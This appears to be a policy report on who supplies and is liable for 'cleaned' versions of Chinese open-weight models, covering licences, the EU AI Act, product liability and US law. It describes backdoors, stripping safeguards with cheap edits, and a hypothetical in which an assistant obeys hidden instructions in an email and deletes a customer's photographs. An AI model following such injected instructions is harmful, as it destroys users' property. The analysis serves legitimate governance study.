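Both cleaned models were ageing, and hosts routinely retire old models. DeepSeek released an updated R1, called R1-0528, on 28 May 2025, 14 weeks after Perplexity released its cleaned copy and six weeks after Microsoft released its own. Neither company appears to have cleaned the update, although it did badly in CAISI's censorship tests. This apparent failure to clean the newer model is better evidence of under-supply than the retirement of the old copies.

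Microsoft kept adding Chinese models. *Introducing DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro in Microsoft Foundry* (RashaudSavage, 2026) announced two on 30 April, two months after MAI-DS-R1 left. In June the company released its own reasoning model. *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) advertises training data that is "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade" and not copied from other laboratories. Microsoft seems to have found it more valuable to own a model than to clean someone else's again. The cleaned MAI-DS-R1 weights were still available to download from Microsoft's Hugging Face page in July 2026.

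### What the suppliers gained

Each company that cleaned a model had a way to benefit from the work without charging for the cleaned model. Perplexity got publicity, helped by the model's name, which recalls American independence. It also needed a model that would answer its search customers' questions, and it sold Sonar Reasoning, a search product based on DeepSeek-R1, as "uncensored and hosted in US datacenters".

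Hirundo evaluates and repairs models for organisations that run them, so its free copy of Qwen3-Coder works as an advertisement. Multiverse Computing sells its technique for altering models, and its *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) offers the models for private deployment or through the company's paid service. Nous wanted a model for its range, and Microsoft had a cloud business to supply.

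These motives explain why companies publish cleaned models even though the simple theory predicts that few would. They also help to explain why companies stop updating them. An uncensored copy of a famous model is no longer news by its fourth update. A company that cleans models to win consulting work needs a good demonstration, but has little reason to maintain it for people who will never become customers.

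### What the hosts promise

Many customers rent Chinese models from an American host and may assume that the host has examined them. When Microsoft added R1 to its catalogue in January 2025, it announced that the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming is a search for ways to make a model misbehave. According to Just Security, this is the only time a major provider has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, and Amazon and Google have never done so. They may test models without announcing it, but customers cannot rely on tests that the companies have not described.

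Just Security also argues that Microsoft has since retreated, which is only partly right. In its current documentation, Microsoft states that it has evaluated the models it sells directly and that all others "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". It advises customers to do their own testing in both cases. Just Security counts Chinese open-weight models among the untested ones, but according to Microsoft's list from mid-2026, it sells several of them directly, including DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. The Qwen and GLM models on the list come from partners, so the disclaimer covers them. Microsoft says that models from partners and outside contributors make up the "vast majority" of the catalogue.

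A customer who follows Microsoft's advice on replacing a model can lose Microsoft's evaluation. Microsoft sold DeepSeek V3.1 directly and suggested V4 Flash as one of two replacements, but the same list shows V4 Flash as a partner's model.

Microsoft's evaluation may not cover censorship anyway. When Microsoft developed MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 with the censorship removed, it found that the original gave uncensored answers to only 30.7% of its test prompts on blocked subjects. The page on which it sells the original, Microsoft's *DeepSeek-R1*, warns about harmful content and weak resistance to jailbreaks but does not mention political censorship. The testing tools Microsoft offers customers check for hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, copyrighted text and jailbreaks, but not for political slant or backdoors, and they work best in English.

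### A licence that reaches the cleaned copy

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter the model and sell the result. Moonshot's licences have been more restrictive. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required the largest commercial users to display the model's name. K3's licence is stricter still and could affect whether a large host would pay to clean the model.

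The licence published in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* allows anyone to modify K3 and distribute the result. But companies in the "Model as a Service" business, which give outsiders access to a language model with meaningful control over what goes into it, need a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates have total revenue, from any source, above $20 million in any 12 months. They need the agreement before using K3 "or its derivative works for any commercial purpose", which includes a cleaned copy. The technology newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and reports that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

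Suppose a small laboratory with no hosting business cleans K3. It can publish the weights without asking Moonshot. A company can use those weights internally under an exemption for uses that don't make the model or its output available to others. A firm may also build K3 into a feature of its own product without becoming a model host, although very large products must display the Kimi K3 name. But a major cloud company must make a deal with Moonshot before it can sell access to the cleaned weights.

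This matters because K3 is so large that few companies can run it themselves. Outlook Business, an Indian magazine, reports that Moonshot is seeking revenue-sharing deals with American cloud companies and has reportedly signed some with smaller platforms. In the earlier invented example, a host spent $3 million on cleaning and earned an extra $3.5 million from customers as a result. If Moonshot took more than a seventh of that $3.5 million, the host would lose money on the cleaning, though it could still make money by hosting the original model.

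Moonshot could also refuse permission or set conditions on changes to the model. No public evidence shows that it has done so with a cleaned copy, and a company that earns a share of the revenue might welcome a version that sells better abroad. But a host cannot know the terms before it negotiates, so it may have to either negotiate before it has anything to sell or spend money on a product it might not be allowed to offer.

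### The case for leaving it to the market

The gaps in the table may not matter much. Removing refusals from a popular model probably costs less than $300,000, which is little for a cloud company. Volunteers also do some of the work. In June 2024, *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (Willison, 2024) described how Leonard Lin had spent a weekend investigating a Qwen model's censorship. Qwen3.8-27B already has two cleaned versions from companies and at least one from a hobbyist. If customers wanted a cleaned DeepSeek V4, somebody could make one fairly quickly.

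Many buyers use Chinese models for work in which politics rarely comes up. DoorDash's technology chief said the company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6 (Fortune, 2026). The American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early post-training data for its Inkling model, which showed almost no Chinese state propaganda in Nous's test. Thinking Machines evidently got useful work out of a Chinese model without passing on much of its politics, and it needed no public cleaning programme to do so.

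Other firms may do the same privately. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, and nobody outside the company knows whether the customisation dealt with censorship. A table of published models would miss such work, which could fully meet the needs of the customers concerned. A company can also reasonably decline to pay to remove a deliberate backdoor that nobody has found.

Sales and downloads seem to support this view. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) makes the argument in its title. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen has been downloaded more than three billion times and that Airbnb and Uber use it.

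This is a good argument about refusals and about companies that know what they are using, but it is weaker about everything else. Adoption figures show that many people accept a cheap censored model, but not that they would turn down a clean one at the same price. Many don't know they have a choice. Cursor's customers didn't when the company launched a model built on Kimi. Low-cost volunteer work also tends to go unchecked. *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) summarises Hirundo's tests as showing that a Qwen model stripped of its safety training still has political bias. Hirundo sells a remedy, but the point is plausible because a model can remain slanted after it stops refusing.

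### Companies that stay away

Some companies won't use Chinese models at all. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in May 2025 that people greatly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because they are Chinese. Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, reports that Lambert included firms that would run the model on their own machines and whose engineers knew the weights could not send data to China. Their main objection was that outsiders cannot see the training data, so they could not rule out insecure code or a subtler influence on their business.

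More recently, CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, told Albergotti that people in regulated industries were "stuck in paralysis". Staff ask their superiors to approve models based on Chinese ones but get no decision. Financial firms worry, for example, about how such a model would describe risk in the Chinese property market. They also fear public criticism of the kind Cursor faced in March 2026. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) summarises an East Asia Forum article reporting that many governments and users are also wary of Chinese models because of censorship.

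Neither Lambert nor Gorlla says how many of these companies there are, and both have a stake in the subject. Lambert works on OLMo, an American open model that stands to gain if companies avoid Qwen, and Gorlla sells customised models to the firms he describes. Still, their accounts are specific and cover customers whom download figures leave out.

### Too little supply, or too little demand?

A bank that worries about slanted answers on Chinese property might pay for a cleaned model with a credible outside test, and if it cannot buy one, the market has failed to supply it. A coding company that never asks about politics may not want a cleaned model even for free. A company that follows Lambert's reasoning may want assurance, but not from a modified Qwen, because cleaning does not reveal what was in the training data. If most firms that don't use cleaned models are like these last two, cleaning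 more models will not lead many of them to adopt one.

Microsoft probably has the best existing evidence, because it offered R1 and MAI-DS-R1 side by side for about ten months. If customers with general questions mostly chose the cleaned version, its disappearance without a successor suggests that demand existed but Microsoft could not earn enough from it. If they kept using the original, low demand is a better explanation. The usage figures would need careful interpretation, though, because R1's page did not mention the censorship, and customers who chose R1 may not have known about it.

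A host could run a better test with a current model by showing customers results from the same independent tests of the original and the cleaned copy, offering both at one price, and then raising the price of the cleaned copy in steps. If few customers chose the cleaned copy at equal prices, that would mean even informed customers see little value in cleaning. If many chose it but left after a small increase, that would mean they value cleaning, but not enough to pay for much of it. If they accepted a substantial increase and hosts still didn't supply clean models, free riding or licensing would be the likelier obstacle.

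To find out why some companies refuse Chinese models, researchers could see whether they approve a cleaned copy that comes with an independent test report. Approval would show that they had lacked a trustworthy supplier, while a second refusal would show that their real objection was the model's origin. Researchers could also ask firms that have deployed Chinese models, such as Airbnb, what they tested beforehand and whether they changed the models' political answers, to learn how much cleaning happens in private.

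Even if demand for cleaning were clearly low, firms might still clean too little, because customers don't count the benefit to outsiders. If only 50 of the 500 deployers in the invented example valued cleaning, no host would spend $3 million on it. But if all 500 installed the clean copy anyway, people outside those companies would gain $10 million.

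## Who is legally responsible today?

Customers have little reason to pay to protect outsiders, but liability law can give firms a reason to protect them by letting victims recover their losses. Whether it does so for a faulty model depends on which company in a long supply chain the victim can sue.

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese developer releases a model's weights. A small European modifier retrains the model to remove political censorship and publishes it under a new name, but the retraining accidentally makes the model more likely to follow hostile instructions hidden in emails. A host sells access to the retrained model, and a deployer uses it in an assistant that organises people's home files. The assistant reads a stranger's email, follows hidden instructions in it, and deletes a customer's family photographs, which had no backup.

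No court appears to have decided a case like this. The European Union has detailed rules that cover much of the issue. In the United States, responsibility depends mostly on older state law about negligence and defective products.

### What the AI Act asks of the developer

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a language model normally counts as one if training it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The provider, usually the developer, must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

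The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as the original DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

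Providers of free models have fewer duties. If the licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model, the provider doesn't have to write either set of documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. R1's MIT licence appears to qualify. Kimi K3's probably does not, because the Commission rejects licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, as K3's does for large hosts.

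For a model without systemic risk, none of these duties concerns censorship, slanted answers or backdoors. The exemption also makes cleaning a little harder, because records of how a developer trained and tested its model would help a modifier decide where to look for faults. It also means the developer may have no representative in the EU whom a victim could sue.

### When does a modifier become a provider?

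The Act doesn't specify when someone who alters a model takes on the provider's duties. In the European Commission's view, this happens only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the alteration took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

For language models, the guidelines suggest estimating training compute at six operations per weight for every token, as in the earlier costing. R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a modifier would become a provider at about a third of that, 1.1 × 10²⁴.

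A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk. The table compares three cleaning runs with the one-third threshold and the lower fixed threshold. The earlier assumptions of 2,000 tokens per answer and three passes through the data still apply. The 27-billion-weight model is hypothetical and is assumed to have been trained on 36 trillion tokens of text, the most in any of the Commission's examples.

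| Cleaning run | Operations | Share of the one-third threshold | Share of the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 with 40,000 examples, as Perplexity used | 5.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.005% | 0.16% |
| R1 with 460,000 examples, as Microsoft used | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.06% | 1.8% |
| 27-billion-weight model with 40,000 examples | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.002% | 0.12% |

Perplexity would have needed about 820 million examples to reach the one-third threshold. Editing the weights directly can use almost no training computation. Evaluations don't count toward the threshold, so no amount of testing would make a modifier a provider.

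The Act therefore covers almost no one who cleans a model. Modifiers have less paperwork as a result, but they also don't have to tell users what they changed. Even a modifier above the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

The test measures how much work someone did, which can be a poor guide to its effect. Someone could strip a powerful model's safeguards with an edit that takes little compute. This might greatly increase the model's risk but still fall far below the threshold. The Commission could still argue that this person is a provider, because it calls the one-third figure only "indicative". Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

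The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment changed only one paragraph in the articles on general-purpose models, which concerns codes of practice. It did not change the one-third rule, because that rule comes from the guidelines.

Another amended article could affect modifiers. It requires a company that makes a "high-risk" AI system, such as a tool for choosing job applicants, to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its AI model, covering the information and technical access the company needs. The exemption for suppliers of most free components does not cover general-purpose models. A modifier whose model ends up in a hiring tool might therefore need such an agreement with the toolmaker, even though the modifier is not a provider. It is unclear whether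 someone who only posts a file on a website counts as a supplier. The duty may not matter for some time, because the amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Which harms can a European customer claim for?

The Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability law, so a modifier far below the one-third threshold may still have to pay compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless.

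The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly makes software a product, which was uncertain under the 1985 directive it replaces. Its recitals, or explanatory notes, include AI systems as an example and cover software whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The deployer's assistant is therefore a product. A bare file of weights is a harder case, because the recitals exclude "information" and the mere source code of software. No court has decided whether that exclusion covers weights.

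A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and weak cybersecurity can make it defective. But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for some kinds of harm.

| What the faulty model does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Gives a false account of the Tiananmen killings | No |
| Exposes someone's private texts | Not for the leak itself, though data protection law may help |
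| Causes a purely financial loss | No |
| Deletes a company's records | No |
| Deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, unless they can restore them at no cost |
| Causes an injury | Yes, if a defect in the product caused it |

The directive therefore gives firms almost no reason to remove censorship and slant, the faults with the strongest evidence. It gives them more reason to make models harder to hijack, at least in consumer products.

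### Who pays for the photographs?

The customer can most easily bring a claim against the deployer, which made the assistant and is therefore liable for defects in it and in any component it built in. The deployer can't avoid this liability through its terms of service, and the role of the stranger who sent the email doesn't reduce it. The customer has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. If technical complexity makes proving the defect or the link excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the deployer proves otherwise. A deployer with consumer customers therefore has good reason to want a properly cleaned model and to test it.

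The customer could also claim against the modifier in one of two ways. The simpler way relies on the rule that a company is liable as a manufacturer if it puts its own name or trademark on a product and presents itself as the manufacturer. Perplexity, Microsoft and Nous all gave their cleaned models new names, so they might struggle to argue that a Chinese company was the only manufacturer.

The other way is to show that the modifier made a "substantial modification". Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, the change must both alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. In the invented case, retraining made hijacking easier, so the modifier probably meets both conditions. A modifier that removed censorship without adding any danger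 would fail the second condition, and could compare itself to a repairer, whom the European Parliament and Council exempt in the recitals. This sensibly encourages modifiers to clean carefully, but it also discourages them from cleaning at all.

Someone who substantially modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part they did not affect. A garage that replaced a car's brakes can easily show this if the airbag later fails. But retraining can change nearly all of a model's weights, so an unaffected part is hard to identify. If a backdoor in the original model survived the cleaning, the modifier could show that the same trigger works on both copies. No court has decided whether that would be enough.

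A hobbyist is much safer from liability because the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A nonprofit laboratory will usually qualify too. If a deployer builds the exempt software into a commercial product, the deployer, not the hobbyist, is liable for its defects.

Companies that give cleaned models away are less likely to qualify, because supplying something for free can still be a commercial activity. The recitals' example is products supplied in a sponsoring campaign. Hirundo's free Qwen model is advertising for its repair service, and Perplexity gained publicity from R1 1776, so a court might well consider both commercial. It is also unclear whether weights without their training code and data count as open-source software, since the recitals describe such software as having openly shared source code.

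A small modifier can at least limit what it owes other businesses. The directive allows a deployer to agree to waive reimbursement from a small software company whose component proves defective, but the injured customer can still sue that company.

Whether the host is liable depends on how a court classifies it. If it counts as the maker of a component, it is liable for defects in that component. If it is only a distributor, it can avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU, or whoever distributed the product to it, within a month of the customer's request.

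This could shift liability onto a European modifier. If a host offered the original Chinese model, downloaded directly from a developer with no importer or representative in the EU, it might have nobody to name or might itself count as the importer. Either way, it would be liable. If it offers the cleaned copy, it can name the European modifier. Cleaning would then protect the host by exposing the modifier to liability, so hosts would have a reason to want models cleaned by European firms, but those firms would have a reason not to supply them.

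The Chinese developer is liable too, if it released the model as part of its business. But the customer can claim the full amount from any liable company and will probably choose one in Europe, which would then have to recover the developer's share in China. The developer might also have a defence, because a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that results from complying with legal requirements. CrowdStrike suspects that DeepSeek-R1's insecure code is a side effect of political training, which Chinese law may effectively require. The directive does not specify whether a foreign government's requirements count.

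Manufacturers can also escape liability if the best scientific and technical knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. Nobody can reliably find a well-hidden backdoor in a large model, so this defence might protect every company in the chain, whether or not it searched. But what a particular company knew is irrelevant, so a company that ignores a scanner capable of finding the backdoor may lose the defence. As scanners improve, this could give companies a strong reason to use them.

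### Where the directive is law

A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so each member state must first write it into national law. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many states may miss it. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in the summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states, including Germany, had draft legislation, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reported on 1 December that Germany's new law would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

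Until a state writes the new directive into its national law, customers there must rely on existing law, including rules based on the 1985 directive. Those older rules still cover products already on the market, but a substantially modified product counts as new. If a company substantially modifies R1 and releases the cleaned copy in 2027, the new directive could cover that copy while the original stays under the old rules. The company would also be exposed to claims for ten years, even if it stopped maintaining the model within months.

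States have some freedom to allow or exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products. A deployer might therefore be liable in Finland, but not in Germany, for the effects of an undetectable backdoor.

Denmark's plans would favour distributors that leave a model unchanged. Once a victim has proved the defect, the harm and the link between them, a distributor would have to prove that it did not make the product dangerous. A host that serves the original weights could prove this fairly easily, but one that had retrained them would have to show that retraining was not the cause. It is uncertain whether EU law allows Denmark to keep this rule.

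Courts will need time to settle these questions because the new rules cover only products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 (Wolf Theiss, *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026).

### Negligence in the United States

An American customer can sue for negligence by showing that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand described reasonable care as a comparison of costs. A company is careless if it fails to take a precaution and

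*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose a faulty model gives a deployer a 2% chance of causing a $1 million injury, an expected loss of $20,000. If a cleaned copy is available for free and switching to it costs $12,000, not switching is careless. If no cleaned copy exists and making one would cost the deployer $290,000, keeping the original is not careless. Publishing a cleaned copy can therefore raise the standard of care for everyone else. Deployers then have a legal reason to use the copy, but whoever paid to make it is not compensated under the law.

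Courts rarely apply the formula so mechanically, and they also look at what other companies do. A host could point out that its competitors don't clean models either. That would help, but it might not be enough, because a court can find that an entire industry has been careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios.

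### Is a model a product in America?

Product liability would let the customer win without proving carelessness, at least for some defects, but American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

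The distinction between design and ideas weakens the product liability claims of anyone harmed by a slanted answer. In 1991 another federal court rejected such a claim from two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, because the ideas in a book were not a product. A false history of Tiananmen looks much more like the contents of that book than like a defective machine.

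The customer with the deleted photographs might also lose. These claims generally require an injury or damage to property, and courts disagree about whether lost data is property. Companies with purely financial losses usually have to rely on their contracts, which often limit what they can recover.

### Licences and other people's customers

Most open-weight licences offer no such contract claim. Under the MIT licence that covers R1, DeepSeek supplies the model "as is", gives no warranty and accepts no liability. American courts usually enforce such terms between businesses, so a deployer that downloads R1 has little chance of recovering its losses from DeepSeek. A modifier can add a similar disclaimer to protect itself from deployers' claims.

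The deployer's customer never accepted either licence, so the disclaimers in them generally don't prevent an injured customer from suing in tort, which includes negligence and product liability. But the customer probably accepted the deployer's own terms, which may limit damages or require private arbitration. Even so, courts often refuse to let a company disclaim responsibility for injuries to consumers.

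### A judgment nobody can collect

Suing the Chinese developer in America can fail at several stages. The court first needs authority over the company. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that a worker injured by a British machine could not sue its manufacturer in New Jersey, because the manufacturer had not directed its business at that state. It is unclear whether courts would treat posting weights for the whole world to download differently. The customer must then deliver the legal papers through official channels in China, which can take many months.

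If the developer ignores the case, the customer may win by default but still has to find assets to seize. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments since 2017, but the customer cannot count on it. A $1 million claim with a 50% chance of success and a 5% chance of collecting after a win is worth $25,000 before legal fees.

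Court awards against Chinese companies can be hard to collect, but cutting off their American business may help. In 2010 a federal court in Louisiana awarded seven Virginia families about $2.6 million against Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese company whose plasterboard had given off corrosive gas in their homes. Taishan did not pay until 2015, after the judge had barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States. In 2019 it agreed to settle many other claims for $248 million. Similar pressure might work on Alibaba, which has a large international business to protect, but it would have much less effect on a startup with no American assets.

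### The modifier's extra risk in America

An American victim is more likely to sue a company in the United States than one abroad, and a company that modified the model can be easier to hold liable than one that hosted it unchanged. Texas law, for example, generally protects a seller that did not make the product, unless the seller altered it and the alteration caused the harm. The protection also does not apply if the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, so even a company that hosts a Chinese model unchanged may be liable for harm the model causes. The law is also unsettled on whether hosting a model makes a company a seller.

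Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act may also protect a website that only stores the file, because it shields online services from many claims over content that someone else created. No court appears to have decided whether it covers model weights. If it does, it would help a modifier much less, because the modifier created part of the file.

A modifier's promises add to its legal risk. In many states, someone who takes on a safety task, even for free, must do it with reasonable care if other people rely on the work. If a modifier advertises a model as free of backdoors and a deployer therefore skips its own tests, an injured customer could argue that the promise contributed to the harm. Regulators can also treat a false promise as deceptive advertising. A host that makes no claims about a model avoids both problems. The modifier can reduce them by publishing exactly what it tested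 and promising nothing more.

The modifier may also have to pay for the developer's faults. Suppose a jury awards a victim $1 million and finds the Chinese developer 90% responsible and an American modifier 10%. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the modifier owes $100,000 and the victim may never collect the rest. In states that hold each defendant liable for the whole amount, the modifier could owe the full $1 million, with little hope of recovering $900,000 from the developer in China.

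## Would new liability rules make the right party pay?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. A loss should therefore usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party will then take any precaution that costs less than the harm. Current law often does the opposite with a faulty open-weight model. The developer may be beyond the reach of the courts, and a company that alters the model can face more legal risk than one that leaves it alone. Several American proposals would change who pays, but few deal specifically with open weights and none addresses cleaning models.

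### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

The developer seems the obvious party to hold liable for a fault that comes from training, because it knows what it trained the model on and can correct one file before anyone copies it. But Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later refined the principle to place liability on the party best placed to compare the two costs and act on the comparison. A Chinese developer that must satisfy its own government can't freely remove censorship, however much an American court makes it pay. It has more freedom to fix accidental security weaknesses, as the improvement from DeepSeek's models to GLM-5.2 suggests.

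A modifier may have the skill to remove a fault cheaply, but it often has little money and earns nothing from the people who use its copy. If modifiers had to pay for every fault they failed to remove, a company that tried to clean a model would be worse off than one that did nothing. The faults a modifier adds are the only ones it can clearly avoid more cheaply than anyone else.

A host can test a model once for all its customers and replace it for all of them at the same time. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues against making such companies pay, because developers push liability onto smaller firms with "little ability to test or fix the underlying model". That argument is good for closed models but much weaker for open weights, which a host can inspect and retrain.

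The deployer knows what its product does, and can put an agent in a sandbox or check the code it writes. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) concludes that liability for open-source AI should fall first on the deployer that adapts it for a specific purpose. It recommends that developers and deployers share liability for hostile inputs, because both can reduce the risk. Holding the deployer liable makes sense for harm that depends on how it uses a model, such as letting an assistant delete files without asking. But deployers who are liable may still not pay to clean the weights.

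### The 500 deployers again

In the earlier hypothetical example, cleaning a model costs $3 million. For each of 500 deployers, it prevents $30,000 of harm, $10,000 to the deployer and $20,000 to outsiders. The table shows what happens if the law makes one party bear the whole loss.

| Who bears the loss | Loss if nobody cleans the model | Would it spend $3 million? |
|---|---|---|
| One deployer | $30,000 | No |
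| A host with 50 deployers | $1.5 million | No |
| A host with 200 deployers | $6 million | Yes |
| A developer answerable for all 500 | $15 million | Yes, if it expects to have to pay |

Liability triples what each deployer has at stake to $30,000, but that is still only a hundredth of the $3 million cost of cleaning the model. Without liability, the host with 200 deployers would lose $1 million by cleaning it. If the host is liable for $6 million of harm, cleaning saves it $3 million. The number of deployers a host needs for cleaning to break even falls from 300 to 100.

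Deployer liability could produce the same result indirectly. Each deployer would pay up to $30,000 for a clean model, so a host with 200 customers could in principle charge them $6 million in total. But if competition limited the host to half of that, it would break even. Making the host liable gives it a reason to clean the model even when it can't raise its prices.

Liability for deployers is more useful once a clean copy exists. If installing it costs $12,000, as assumed earlier, a deployer that bears the full $30,000 loss will switch to it. This suggests making hosts liable for the models they serve, and deployers liable for the models they download and run themselves.

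These figures assume that victims can trace the harm, that cleaning works and that courts decide accurately. Suppose victims recover only 60% of their losses and cleaning removes only 71% of the faults. Cleaning would then save the host with 200 deployers about $2.6 million, less than it costs. If courts couldn't tell whether a clean or a faulty model caused the harm, and blamed the host either way, cleaning would save the host nothing.

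### An order the White House abandoned

The American proposal closest to host liability never took effect. In July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that the White House had considered an executive order on Chinese models in 2025. The order would have let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who wanted to avoid burdening innovation stopped it, along with other restrictions under discussion. The account comes from one unnamed source, and no text of the order is public.

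An order like this would have put the cost on hosting companies, which can test a model for many customers. But hosts cannot honestly guarantee that a model has no backdoor, so careful ones might have dropped Chinese models instead of cleaning them. The order apparently concerned security breaches, so it would not have covered slanted answers. It is also unclear how the order could have worked, since a president cannot ordinarily create a new right to sue without Congress.

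The administration has not settled what to do instead. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's August framework for reviewing new models explicitly does not restrict open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the article, described limits on Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing. According to Semafor, a senior official in July left open the possibility of further executive action on Chinese open models.

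### A bill that could make American firms stand in for Chinese ones

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. Its findings refer to teenagers who died after using chatbots and don't mention open weights, but its definitions are broad enough to cover open-weight models. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee.

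The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. They would also be liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if they had been careful. Deployers would normally not be liable for the developer's faults. The bill's definition of a deployer includes anyone who operates a system for others, so it probably covers hosts.

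The deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is outside the court's authority, insolvent or otherwise impossible to hold to account, although the deployer can try to recover the money later. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss the deployer unless it has done something wrong itself. A company hosting Alibaba's Qwen might therefore be less likely to be held liable than one hosting a model from a startup with no American business. This rule resembles the abandoned order, but it would apply to developers from any country and to companies that run a model only for themselves.

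Foreign developers would also have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making a system available there. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a developer that failed to do so. The requirement would save a victim months of trying to deliver papers in China, but it would not create any American assets to seize, and it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

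A deployer that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the developer's liability. A modification is substantial only if it alters the product's purpose, function or design and the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. R1's MIT licence permits any alteration, so someone who cleaned R1 could argue that DeepSeek had authorised the work.

The bill also excludes a modification that "solely reduces or mitigates a new or additional risk". This exclusion comes closer to protecting cleaners than anything else in these proposals, but its wording fits cleaning badly. Censorship already in the original model may not count as a "new or additional" risk. "Solely" is also hard to satisfy, because retraining can affect the whole model. If cleaning removes a political bias but makes the model easier to hijack, the modifier probably loses the protection.

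Other proposals in Congress focus on AI agents. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack into systems (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Both proposals are more relevant to hijacking than to censorship. Hawley's support does not guarantee Republican votes, since his position is at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

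### Strict liability, with hosts in or out

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI developers under current law if judges regard AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Legislatures would probably have to impose it instead.

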